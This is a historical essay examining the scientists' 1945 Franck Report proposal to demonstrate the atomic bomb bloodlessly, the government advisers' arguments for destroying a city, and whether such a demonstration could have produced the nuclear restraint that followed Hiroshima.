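# Could a Bloodless Demonstration of the Atomic Bomb Have Produced the Restraint That Followed Hiroshima?

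## The 1945 proposal to show the atomic bomb before using it

In June 1945, seven scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb to witnesses from other nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before using it on a city. A demonstration here means a nuclear explosion that a government announces in advance and carries out where it will kill nobody, in front of witnesses. The American government rejected the proposal. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 15 August. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

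A common explanation for that record is horror at what the bombs did to the people of the two cities. If that is right, a demonstration would have spared those people but would not have produced the restraint. But if horror was only part of the cause, or none of it, a demonstration might have secured much of the same restraint without killing anyone. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing what the scientists proposed and why they thought it would work.

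### Chicago and Washington in the spring of 1945

The seven worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory of the University of Chicago, or Met Lab. Its scientists had built the first nuclear reactor, designed the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and developed the chemistry for extracting it. *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (Yoshida and von Hippel, 2016) explains that once these tasks were complete, some of them began to think about what nuclear weapons would mean after the war. The staff at Los Alamos in New Mexico were still rushing to assemble the bombs, and *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) finds that few people there questioned whether to go on. Michael Krepon similarly writes in *The Franck Report* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) that the Chicago scientists had the time and the distance for second thoughts.

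Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, while the war against Japan went on. American bombers had leveled nearly 16 square miles of Tokyo on the night of 9 March and killed 90,000 people, according to Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. Japan had not given in, and the destruction of a city from the air was no longer new by the time the atomic bomb was ready. In June the battle for Okinawa was drawing to a close. American commanders planned to continue the blockade and the bombing through the summer and to invade the Japanese home islands from 1 November.

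Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee in early May to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists its members: Stimson, three leaders of wartime science (Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton), Ralph Bard of the Navy, William Clayton of the State Department, and James Byrnes, who would soon become Secretary of State. Its Scientific Panel consisted of four physicists: Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, and Met Lab director Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. In meetings on 31 May and 1 June, the Committee agreed to recommend dropping the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

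Arthur Compton briefed his Chicago staff on 2 June. According to the Department of Energy's history, he reported the Committee's conclusions, but Byers thinks he withheld the advice to use the bomb at once. It is therefore unclear whether the Chicago scientists knew they were arguing against a recommendation the Committee had already adopted. They formed their own committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate who headed the laboratory's chemistry division. Its other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had helped to start the project in 1939. Rabinowitch did most of the drafting and later credited Franck and Szilard with the emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

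They finished their memorandum, now known as the Franck Report, on 11 June, and Franck took it to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the memorandum. The table gives the main dates of these months, mostly from the government papers that Burr (2005) collected in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*.

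| Date in 1945 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early May | Stimson forms the Interim Committee |
| 8 May | Germany surrenders |
| 31 May and 1 June | The Interim Committee agrees to recommend using the bomb on Japan without warning |
| 11 June | Franck's committee completes its report |
| 16 June | The Scientific Panel advises direct military use |
| 18 June | President Truman and the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the plan to invade Japan on 1 November |
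| 21 June | The Interim Committee reaffirms its advice |
| July | The Met Lab polls its scientists |
| 16 July | The Trinity test in New Mexico, the first nuclear explosion |
| 17 July | Szilard completes his petition to Truman |
| 6 August | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 8 August | The Soviet Union declares war on Japan |
| 9 August | The United States bombs Nagasaki; Soviet troops invade Manchuria |
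| 15 August | Japan surrenders |

### The argument of the Franck Report

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the premise that scientists could promise no efficient defense against nuclear attack, although they had often found defenses against other weapons they invented. Protection would have to come from politics, ideally through an international authority that made war impossible, or at least through a specific international agreement barring a nuclear arms race.

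The seven then considered three ways the United States might manage without an agreement. The first was to keep its discoveries secret. They thought this would work for a few years at most, because the basic facts were common knowledge. British scientists knew nearly everything the Americans did, and Russian scientists had understood the essentials in 1940. The second was to buy up the world's uranium, but the old Czechoslovak mines lay outside Western control, and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, probably had large deposits of its own. The third was to rely on American factories to build more and better bombs than anyone else. The seven thought a larger arsenal would give little safety because the attacker had such a great advantage. A rival who feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first, and could hide bombs in American cities beforehand and set them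 off together.

They estimated that a nation with ten tons of nuclear explosive could hope to destroy the industry and most of the population in an area of 500 square miles or more. Without an agreement, the only defense they could see was to scatter American industry and city populations until no area of that size was worth attacking. They admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, but raised it to show what the country would have to consider if diplomacy failed.

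The Franck Report predicted that a nuclear arms race would be under way by the morning after America's "first demonstration of the existence of nuclear weapons". "Demonstration" here means any first showing of the bomb, including an attack. The report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. Industrialists who met the Interim Committee on 1 June put the lead over the Soviet Union at three to ten years. The scientists' forecast proved good, as the first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

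What they wanted was international control, meaning an authority with powers of inspection over atomic energy in every country. "No paper agreement can be sufficient," they wrote, since no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. They sketched two levels of control:

- An international board could ration uranium ore, with agents at the mines, so that no country received enough to separate fissionable material on a large scale. This was the simpler way, but it would also rule out nuclear power.
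- Nations that trusted each other more could allow unlimited production and keep exact books on every pound of uranium. They might also dilute the purified material with other isotopes, so that anyone who wanted to make bombs from it would first need two or three years to develop a way of purifying it again.

Officials in Washington had already heard the idea of international control. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to be open with the Soviet Union, and Churchill angrily refused. That September, Bush and Conant warned Stimson of a global arms race and of the need for international inspection. Franck's committee added that the way the bomb was first revealed would affect the chances of control.

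That claim depends on trust. The seven reasoned that every great power had reason to dread nuclear war, and that Russia too would "shudder" at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad in an instant. They concluded that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could stand in the way of an agreement. Much of their argument depends on this step, in which Franck and his colleagues more or less took fear of the bomb for granted. They assumed that any government would want an agreement once it understood the weapon, but would lack confidence in the country that had it first.

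A surprise attack on a city would destroy that confidence. They doubted anyone would believe that a nation which had secretly prepared such an indiscriminate weapon, and suddenly released it, sincerely wanted it abolished. They also doubted the military gain, since ordinary bombing would already have reduced Japan's largest cities to ashes. They weighed that gain against the loss of trust and a "wave of horror and repulsion" around the world. They counted this horror only as a harm, because they expected people to direct it at the United States. They did not consider in the memorandum that people might instead be horrified by the weapon itself, and that this might make an agreement easier to reach.

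One sentence shows how seriously they took the danger to their country's name. Army censors scratched it out so thoroughly that for decades no published version contained it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, made it out from an original copy in the National Archives, in an update of 2014. The seven feared that early, unannounced use might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany". (Wellerstein is not quite sure of the word "nascent".)

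The committee also compared the bomb with poison gas. The United States held large stocks of gas but did not use them, and recent polls had found that the public would disapprove of gas even if it brought a quicker victory over Japan. The committee thought this attitude partly irrational, since gas was in its view no more inhuman than bombs and bullets. It still concluded that Americans might not approve of atomic attack if they knew what it did, and that once people learned the potential of nuclear weapons, they would support every attempt to make their use impossible. The committee was predicting that knowledge would be enough and that nobody needed to die first. The comparison supports this prediction less well than the committee supposed, because armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and the public that recoiled from it in 1945 had real victims to remember.

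So far the seven had assumed that nations could agree to control the bomb. If they could not, and an arms race was inevitable, the seven thought America should delay the start of the race by putting off even a demonstration. Without one, other nations would enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", because they would not know for certain that the "thing does work". Any explosion the world noticed, whether in a desert or over a city, would give them that knowledge. But the seven also saw risks in waiting. The American public might not pay for further work without a demonstration, and news might leak out anyway and make other nations more suspicious. They left the country's political leaders to weigh these risks against the benefits of delay. Their support for a demonstration thus depended on a real prospect of control, but they opposed a surprise attack in either case.

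### The terms of the proposal

The proposal is only a few sentences long. It called for a demonstration before "representatives of all United Nations", which in June 1945 still meant the wartime alliance against Germany and Japan. Yoshida and von Hippel put the number of America's allies at 25, including the Soviet Union. Japan was not among the proposed witnesses. Most later discussion concerns a demonstration staged for the Japanese government, which was the Scientific Panel's version of the idea.

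The seven suggested "the desert or a barren island" as the site, or, in their summary, an uninhabited area. The United States would then make a declaration to the world, beginning "You see what weapon we had but did not use," and announce that it was ready to renounce the weapon and join other nations in supervising it. An edited text that circulates as *The "Franck Report"* (1945) has a more guarded declaration, in which America renounces the bomb only if other nations do the same and accept efficient control. The original offer has no such condition, which fits the rest of the argument, since the declaration was meant to show American good faith after the explosion had shown the bomb's power.

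The seven thought the United States could still use the bomb against Japan after the demonstration if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. It might first send Japan an ultimatum to surrender, or at least to evacuate a certain region before its destruction. They saw an advantage in this procedure because other nations would then share the responsibility.

Franck and his colleagues named no island and set no date. They did not discuss what to do if the bomb failed to explode, or how witnesses looking at a bare landscape would learn what such an explosion does to streets and people. The choice of site would have mattered a good deal. Yoshida and von Hippel have since estimated what observers could have seen in two cases near Tokyo. The fireball from a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have reached its brightest after about a second and a half and faded to a tenth of that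 brightness within about eight seconds, leaving no lasting evidence. An explosion over one of the forests within 50 kilometers of the city would have felled and burned trees across an area three kilometers wide, which anyone could have inspected afterwards.

### The poll and the petition

In July, Arthur Compton had the Met Lab's scientists polled. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff outside the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, which he did not poll. Each voter chose the procedure closest to their own opinion.

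| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
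| Withhold the bomb from military use, but demonstrate its effectiveness publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have read these figures in opposite ways because Daniels did not define the "military demonstration" that 46 percent chose. The term could cover a strike on a Japanese base or town, which could kill a great many people. Gest describes both readings in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed the papers up to the head of the project, added the 46 percent to the 15 percent above it and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* added the same 46 percent to the 26 percent below it and reported that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and a chance for Japan to surrender.

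It is safer to count only the two procedures that began with a clearly bloodless demonstration, which drew 55 of 150 votes, or 37 percent. The procedure closest to the Franck Report, a public demonstration with no military use, drew 11 percent, and even that one did not mention allied witnesses or an offer of control. The poll is good evidence that most voters wanted some step short of full use first. It is much weaker evidence of how many accepted Franck's reasoning about trust and the postwar world, because Daniels framed most of the choices around getting Japan to surrender.

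Szilard's first draft of a petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks altogether in the present phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures in Chicago, and he then rewrote it to win broader support. In the final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 co-signers asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published its peace terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. They did not ask for a demonstration. They warned that a nation which set the precedent of using atomic energy for destruction might bear the responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". In a letter of 4 July, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), Szilard had described the first draft as resting on "purely moral considerations",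 whereas the Franck Report argues mostly from American self-interest.

Scientists at the project's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee signed their own version, which did ask for a demonstration. Gest, one of the signers, counted 67 names. The signers wanted the government to show the bomb to the peoples of the world "irrespective of the course of the present conflict", so that world opinion could help preserve peace. None of these papers reached Truman. They arrived at Stimson's office on 1 August, and an assistant put them in the secret file.

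### Ending the war and restraint after it

The Oak Ridge wording separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a demonstration would have made Japan surrender, and whether it would have led nations to hold back from nuclear weapons in the years that followed. The Scientific Panel was answering the question about surrender when it wrote that it could think of no technical demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". The Franck Report is mainly about later restraint, which is also the subject of this report.

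These questions could have different answers. Japan's leaders might have dismissed an explosion on a distant island that badly shook Soviet and British observers. Or a blast near Tokyo might have ended the war without slowing the arms race. Evidence about the Japanese cabinet in August 1945 therefore does little to settle whether a demonstration would have led to restraint. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, Szilard said he did not think a demonstration was "the real issue", because ending a war by threatening violence is just as immoral as ending it by using violence. He believed that negotiation would have been enough.

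Restraint also comes in two forms. Restraint on use means not exploding nuclear weapons in war, and restraint on building means limiting the development, testing, stockpiling or spread of a weapon or technology. Franck's committee wanted both and expected international control to achieve them together. But one can exist without the other. A government that has come to fear the bomb may resolve never to use it first and still hurry to build an arsenal, because it fears being the only one without the bomb.

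Any claim about what a demonstration would have done is counterfactual, so the alternative history has to be specified carefully. The useful comparison is with a history in which the United States shows the bomb and the war ends without an atomic attack on anyone. If Japan had instead fought on after the demonstration and the Allies had then approved an atomic attack on a city, people would still have died from the bomb, and we could not learn from that history whether restraint depended on these deaths.

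Such an ending was at least possible. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Yoshida and von Hippel lean toward the view that the Soviet attack moved Japan's leaders more than the bombs did. Historians still dispute both judgments, but for the question of restraint it is enough that the war could have ended in a similar way.

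Yoshida and von Hippel doubt that restraint would have followed. They write that, given Stalin's paranoia, a demonstration and an offer of international control might not have forestalled the arms race. They also write that leaving the bomb unused at the end of a brutal war might not have created as strong a taboo against it as the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did. They present both views as guesses, and Stalin's paranoia is the only reason they give for either.

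## Why the government's advisers wanted a city destroyed

Franck and his colleagues expected governments to fear the bomb as soon as they understood it. Several of the American government's advisers thought foreign leaders would dismiss an explosion in an empty place. They believed only the visible ruin of a city would frighten nations into giving up some of their independence for peace. If they were right, the later restraint could not have come about without killing people, and the Franck Report's plan would have failed however well the United States carried it out.

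This forecast appears only a sentence or two at a time, in letters, minutes and memoranda. The political scientists Byun and Carson bring many of these documents together in *Performative Violence and the Spectacular Debut of the Atomic Bomb* (2025).

### The objection to an empty desert

In September 1944, some senior officials still supported a harmless first demonstration of the bomb. President Roosevelt asked Bush that month whether the United States should use the bomb on Japan or test it at home and only threaten to use it, as Bush recorded in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*. On 30 September, Bush and Conant urged Stimson to demonstrate the first bomb for the Japanese before using it against them, according to Papers Past's *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report. Some scientists at Los Alamos similarly suggested a staged test in an American desert, before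 foreign observers whom the United States wanted to impress.

Navy Captain William Parsons, who headed the ordnance division at Los Alamos, argued against the desert test in a letter of 25 September to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. He wrote of "tender souls" who could not bear what the bomb might do in battle. He said that a desert, with no people and only sample structures, could not show what the bomb would do to people and buildings if it went off "one thousand feet over Times Square". He predicted that observers would feel "intense disappointment", even at the crater. Oppenheimer told Groves that he agreed completely.

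Parsons was guessing, since he wrote almost ten months before anyone had seen a nuclear explosion. He was also hardly neutral, because his division's job was to turn the device into a weapon.

The same concern for onlookers shaped the choice of target. In May 1945 the Target Committee, a group of officers and scientists who picked the cities, recorded two psychological aims. It wanted the greatest possible effect on Japan and a first use "sufficiently spectacular for the importance of the weapon to be internationally recognized". Kyoto appealed to the committee because it thought the people there were more intelligent and would better appreciate the weapon. Hiroshima was the largest city that the Americans had not yet bombed. One bomb could wreck a large part of it, and the nearby hills might focus the blast. Tokyo ranked lower because it was already mostly rubble.

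Lawrence suggested a "striking but harmless demonstration", and the Interim Committee and its advisers discussed it over lunch on 31 May. He later recorded that Stimson and the others had considered it seriously. They dropped the idea because Oppenheimer could think of nothing spectacular enough to convince the Japanese that further resistance was useless. Oppenheimer, Groves and others felt that the only way to demonstrate the bomb was to attack "a real target of built-up structures". According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they also worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners to the site, and that a later attack would lose its shock. The Committee concluded that day that the United States should give no warning and try to make "a profound psychological impression on as many of the inhabitants as possible".

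As Lawrence remembered it, Oppenheimer's argument required destroying buildings, but not strictly killing the people inside them. An attack on a city evacuated after a warning would have shown the same collapsed streets. The Franck Report soon suggested something similar, an ultimatum to evacuate a region before its destruction. The Interim Committee ruled this out when it decided against any warning, though one member, Ralph Bard, later changed his mind and asked that Japan be given two or three days' notice. The others had a reason for showing onlookers a ruined city, but they gave no separate reason why its inhabitants had to be killed. Parsons came closest, with his remark about the absence of humans in the desert.

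### Killing as a warning to the world

The lunchtime discussion was mostly about Japan. Compton extended the argument to the postwar world on 12 June, in his cover letter forwarding the Franck Report to Stimson. He gave two reasons for doubting the report's advice. Without a "military demonstration", by which he meant an attack, the war might last longer and kill more people. It might also be "impossible to impress the world with the need for national sacrifices" that would bring lasting security.

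Compton did not say what sacrifices he had in mind. He most likely meant the loss of sovereignty that international control required, such as letting foreign inspectors into mines and factories. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *James Hershberg's Interview* (2017), Hershberg, Conant's biographer, says that Conant, Oppenheimer and even Szilard wondered whether only the use of the bomb "in the most terrible way possible" would forewarn the world of a nuclear third world war, so that nations might compromise on sovereignty and accept control.

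In September 1944 Conant and Bush had recommended a demonstration. On the Interim Committee, Conant instead proposed the kind of target it adopted, a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. Hershberg leaves open whether Conant and the others believed in the warning or were rationalizing an attack they knew was coming anyway.

Conant really did fear another war. In the autumn of 1945 he asked Harvard's head librarian what it would take to copy and hide the written record of Western civilization, because he saw a very good chance of its destruction within ten to twenty years. The librarian estimated 500,000 volumes on microfilm, in ten sets, and advised against the project. But the request is evidence only of Conant's fear, and someone equally afraid could as easily have sided with Franck.

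Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist at Los Alamos, made the argument more openly in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), where he refused to join Szilard's protest. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, since the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely nations would use it in a real conflict. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war itself, and for that the public had to know what the scientists had made and understand that the next war would be fatal. For this purpose, he wrote, "Actual combat use might even be the best thing." Wellerstein remarks in Restricted Data's *Martian Perspectives* (2012) that the usual caricature of Teller as Dr. Strangelove would not lead a reader to expect this turn.

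Teller hedged the sentence twice, with "might" and "even". Above all, he wanted to end secrecy, and combat was one way to get the facts out. A demonstration with reporters present might have served him nearly as well. In a later interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that Szilard had written to him proposing a demonstration, that Oppenheimer had talked him out of supporting it, and that he regretted taking the advice. He misremembered the request, since Szilard's petition did not ask for a demonstration. The 1945 letter is better evidence of how he argued at the time, though some of the argument may have come from Oppenheimer.

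The Scientific Panel formally answered the Franck Report on 16 June. In the opening, which Macmillan's *Exploring American Histories* reprints, the four physicists said the first use of the bomb should promote "a satisfactory adjustment of our international relations" and help save American lives. They advised the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb beforehand and, as Yoshida and von Hippel report, to ask for their suggestions on cooperation. This partly agreed with Franck, who feared that secrecy followed by a surprise attack would damage trust. But Stimson had told Truman on 6 June that Russia should learn nothing until the first bomb had fallen on Japan.

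The Panel then described a split among the scientists. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted immediate military use, which they thought would save American lives and improve international prospects. This second group was more concerned with "the prevention of war than with the elimination of this special ...". The Panel leaned toward them, but its only stated reason for rejecting a demonstration was that it could think of none likely to end the war. It gave no argument for the belief that military use would improve international prospects.

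The physicists also said they had no special competence in political, social and military problems. Stimson quoted this disclaimer in his 1947 *Harper's Magazine* article defending the decision to use the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein agrees with it, pointing out on his blog Restricted Data that the physicists were not experts on psychological warfare or Japanese politics and did not know what American codebreakers were learning about Japan's leaders. He suspects that officials may have wanted their opinion partly for the record. The Nuclear Museum similarly notes that one purpose of the Panel was to calm discontented scientists.

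The four advisers may not all have agreed. After Hiroshima, Lawrence told his friend Karl Darrow, another physicist, that he had favored a demonstration. Darrow wrote this down on 9 August to protect Lawrence against later criticism, and recalled hearing that the scientists had argued for about an hour. On 17 August, two days after Japan's surrender, Lawrence wrote back to play the story down. He said that the discussion had taken perhaps ten minutes and that Oppenheimer had pressed hardest for the view that only the destruction of a city would be compelling. Wellerstein doubts the retraction, because Darrow seemed sure of his memory and because the surrender had changed how people saw the bomb. Lawrence had also raised the idea of a demonstration in May, which makes Darrow's version easier to believe. If Darrow was right, one of the four advisers on whom Stimson relied had wanted to try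 a demonstration, and the forecast that it would fail owed a good deal to Oppenheimer's persuasion.

### The first use as a staged display

Historians have long known most of these documents. Byun and Carson use them to explain why American leaders introduced the bomb the way they did, a question most writers pass over. The leaders could have held a demonstration, struck a naval base, warned the inhabitants of a city, or bombed a place of greater symbolic value. Byun and Carson conclude that American leaders chose a surprise attack on a large, intact city because they wanted the world to see the bomb as revolutionary and to revise its estimate of American power.

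Byun and Carson borrow the idea of performative violence from Lee Ann Fujii, a political scientist who studied lynchings and civil war atrocities. Such violence is a message to onlookers about who holds power, and those who commit it often use far more force than their immediate purpose needs. Byun and Carson expect governments to find such displays attractive when their leaders feel weak just as the terms of a new international order are up for negotiation, or when they have a new weapon whose importance outsiders may not grasp.

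American leaders in 1945 doubted they could defeat Russia and were not yet certain the bomb would work. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, had written in 1944 that the United States could probably defend Britain but could not defeat Russia. Stimson later recalled the search for a "badly needed 'equalizer'". He believed the bomb changed humanity's relation to the universe, yet in April 1945 he noted that only "the first actual war trial of the weapon" would make its success certain.

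The most striking evidence is that officials protected the candidate cities from earlier bombing. On 17 May, American air commanders in the Pacific received orders not to bomb Hiroshima, Kyoto or Niigata. On 30 June, Groves asked for a formal ban, with Kokura replacing Kyoto on the list, and the Joint Chiefs issued it at once. Stimson had told Truman on 6 June that he feared the air force would leave Japan so thoroughly bombed that the new weapon "would not have a fair background to show its strength". The Target Committee also declined to specify factories as aiming points, because they were small and scattered around the edges of the cities, and chose to place the first bomb in the center.

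Officials also worried about going too far. Stimson told Truman in the same conversation that he did not want the United States to gain a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He took Kyoto off the target list because its destruction might embitter the Japanese for years and push them toward Russia. After the war, officials wanted to impress the world without disgusting it, so they let pictures of flattened streets circulate but censored or played down what radiation had done to survivors.

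Byun and Carson test their account against three others:

- **A quick surrender.** They accept that American leaders wanted to shock Japan into giving up. They reply that officials mentioned other audiences too often for this to be the whole story.
- **Fear of a dud.** This might explain why the Committee rejected a demonstration, but it does not explain the search for an undamaged city. In the record of the May discussion it comes up only after the objection that a harmless display would not be spectacular enough, and the Panel's June report does not mention it.
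- **Racial hatred and revenge.** The United States began the project with Germany in mind, and officials seldom used racial language when they debated the options in private. Byun and Carson add that a government bent on revenge would have bombed Tokyo or Kyoto.

Byun and Carson's replies on duds are persuasive. Their last point about revenge is weaker, because Tokyo was already in ruins and Kyoto stayed on the list until Stimson intervened. The first rival explanation, that the attack was meant to shock the Japanese government, is the hardest to rule out. An intact city, a surprise attack and a central aiming point would all have served that purpose, so the evidence of staging cannot show which audience mattered most. Byun and Carson have to rely for that on a smaller number of passages in which officials mention other nations.

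Byun and Carson read two of these passages too freely. They say Compton warned that without an attack it would be impossible to impress the world with the bomb's power, but he wrote of impressing the world with the need for national sacrifices. They also say the Panel concluded that a demonstration would fail to promote a satisfactory adjustment of international relations. The Panel named that adjustment as a general aim, but rejected a demonstration because it thought one would not end the war. In both cases Byun and Carson present a hope for peace as a desire for power, or at least blur the two.

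Byrnes told Szilard in May 1945 that possessing and demonstrating the bomb would make Russia "more manageable" in Europe. He wanted other governments to fear the United States, whereas Compton wanted every government, including his own, to fear the next war. Oppenheimer mentioned both kinds of aim when he recalled weighing the effect "on our strength and the stability of the postwar world". All three had reason to want a spectacular explosion, but only fear of the next war leads directly to international control, since fear of a rival's weapon is at least as likely to make a government build its own.

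Byun and Carson establish that influential people believed a harmless explosion would fail to impress. Because their evidence is about what officials expected, it does not show whether foreign observers would have been disappointed.

### The practical objections

In his 1947 article, Stimson objected to a demonstration on practical grounds. He wrote that nothing would have hurt the effort to obtain a surrender more than a demonstration followed by a dud, and that "we had no bombs to waste".

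The risk of a dud depended on the kind of demonstration. Stimson pointed out that the New Mexico test could not prove that a bomb would explode at a set height after falling from an aircraft. That was a fair objection to a demonstration over Japan, but it hardly applied to the Franck Report's desert or barren island, where engineers could have set off a device on the ground or on a tower. After 16 July, they would have been repeating a test that had already worked. The fears about prisoners and Japanese fighter planes also concerned only a site in Japan. A failure in front of Soviet observers would still have been embarrassing, and the observers would have learned how close the Americans were to a bomb, but it would not have stiffened an enemy's resolve as Stimson feared.

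Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* reproduces two documents on the supply of bombs, a schedule that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July and a memorandum from Groves dated 10 August.

| Bomb | Expected date as of 24 July | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb, a design never tested | Early August | Hiroshima, 6 August |
| First plutonium bomb after the New Mexico test | About 6 August | Nagasaki, 9 August |
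| Second plutonium bomb | About 24 August | Ahead of schedule; Groves expected it to be usable within about a week of 10 August |
| Later plutonium bombs | Perhaps three in September, rising to seven or more in December | Japan had surrendered |

Hershberg says that after Nagasaki a third bomb was weeks or even months away, but Groves's memorandum contradicts him, and Wellerstein puts the date at 17 or 18 August. If the United States had used one bomb for a demonstration in early August, it could still have had two ready to use by about the 18th, more than ten weeks before the planned invasion. With a few more weeks, it could have had several more. After the New Mexico test, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that they redesign the bombs, using the uranium in the Hiroshima weapon to make several "composite" ones.

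Soldiers, prisoners and civilians were dying every week that the war continued, which was a reason not to wait. Stimson also could not have known these dates when the Committee made its recommendation in June. But a shortage of bombs explains a preference for speed much better than it explains rejecting a demonstration altogether. Inviting observers to the July test, as the Los Alamos scientists had in effect proposed, would have used no additional bomb, though it would have meant showing them an untried device.

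The most important objection concerns what witnesses would have seen, because Parsons and Oppenheimer rested their case on it. Tokyo Bay is about 15 kilometers across, and Yoshida and von Hippel think that a bomb over the middle would have done no damage on land, though it might have hit fishing boats and coastal ships. A high explosion over water would also have left little dangerous fallout nearby. But the flash would have been a poor spectacle, because it was so brief that few officials would have happened to be looking, and anyone who looked straight at it risked blindness.

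A forest near the city would have been better, because the burned and fallen trees would have remained to be inspected. Yoshida and von Hippel compare the damage with that in Siberia in 1908, when an exploding space rock flattened a forest. The trunks there were still visible decades later.

Yet a circle of felled trees three kilometers wide covers only about seven square kilometers, roughly a sixth of the area that American bombers burned in Tokyo on the night of 9 March. Anyone who judged by acreage would have found it unremarkable, which is close to what Parsons feared. To be frightened, a witness had to know that a single bomb had done it. Invited observers would have known, because they could have examined the site beforehand, watched through dark glass and walked over the ground afterward. Destroying a city did not make the nature of the weapon obvious to everyone either. The leaders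 in Tokyo, 700 kilometers away, had no such view of Hiroshima. The army's reports from the city were accurate, but its commanders reportedly told the cabinet that the bomb could have been a conventional one.

The July test also gives some direct evidence against Parsons. Conant lay on the desert floor about nine kilometers away, facing away from the explosion. He wrote the next day, in notes that Hershberg found in the National Archives, that white light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds, and that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire and the world was ending. He added that perhaps his impression was "only premature on a time scale of years". General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy, wrote that the explosion "had to be witnessed to be realized". Neither man was disappointed, though the test killed nobody, and Conant, who had helped to choose a target full of workers'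 houses, came away with a stark warning.

Conant and Farrell had spent years on the project and knew what the same explosion would do to a city. Soviet or French observers, without that background, might have understood less or suspected a trick. The behavior of the other scientists also gives Parsons some support. Hershberg describes parties and drinking after the test, mixed with awe and relief. When news came of the dead in Japan, there were no parties, and one scientist was physically sick. These scientists had known the bomb's purpose all along, and many had seen the test or heard about it from those who had. They felt awe after the test, and Conant felt dread, but many of them felt horror only when they learned of the victims. Whether restraint depends on dread or on horror is therefore a large part of the dispute, and Compton and Teller did not separate the two.

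### What each side thought was missing

Both camps' arguments went back to Niels Bohr. Early in 1944 he argued that once everybody clearly understood the bomb's power, its "very terribleness" might force nations to change how they dealt with one another. He did not say how everybody would come to understand it. Franck's committee thought an explosion before witnesses would be enough. At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer recalled thinking that a bomb set off "as a firecracker over a desert" was unlikely to be very impressive.

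They agreed on much of what should follow. In November 1945 Conant told a Senate subcommittee that international control was "the only line of defense" against the bomb, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Raps Atom Secrecy* (1945). The Crimson's *Conant Warns of Atom War* reports that he later defended the bombing along the lines of Stimson's article and, in the same remarks, called for an agency to inspect uranium mines and direct the plants that processed the ore. The Franck Report had proposed much the same powers in June 1945. Conant also asked Americans to avoid "hysterical reactions" from dwelling only on the devastation, a request that fits poorly with the idea that the devastation would persuade people.

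Teller and the Panel hoped the bomb would discredit war itself, and they doubted that nations could ban one weapon and go on fighting with the rest. They expected the destruction of a city to achieve much more than the non-use of nuclear weapons in a world that kept its wars and arsenals. The later record of non-use therefore matches their forecast poorly, even if Hiroshima helped bring it about.

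An agreement required both fear and trust, and the scientists disagreed about which was scarce. Franck and his colleagues believed that fear would come easily and trust would not, so the United States should not destroy trust to produce more fear. Compton believed that fear was scarce, and that people who had not seen a city destroyed would never accept inspectors in their factories, however much they trusted the Americans. If he was right, governments that had seen Hiroshima should have been ready to make the national sacrifices he had in mind.

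## What restraint followed 1945, and how much of it Hiroshima explains

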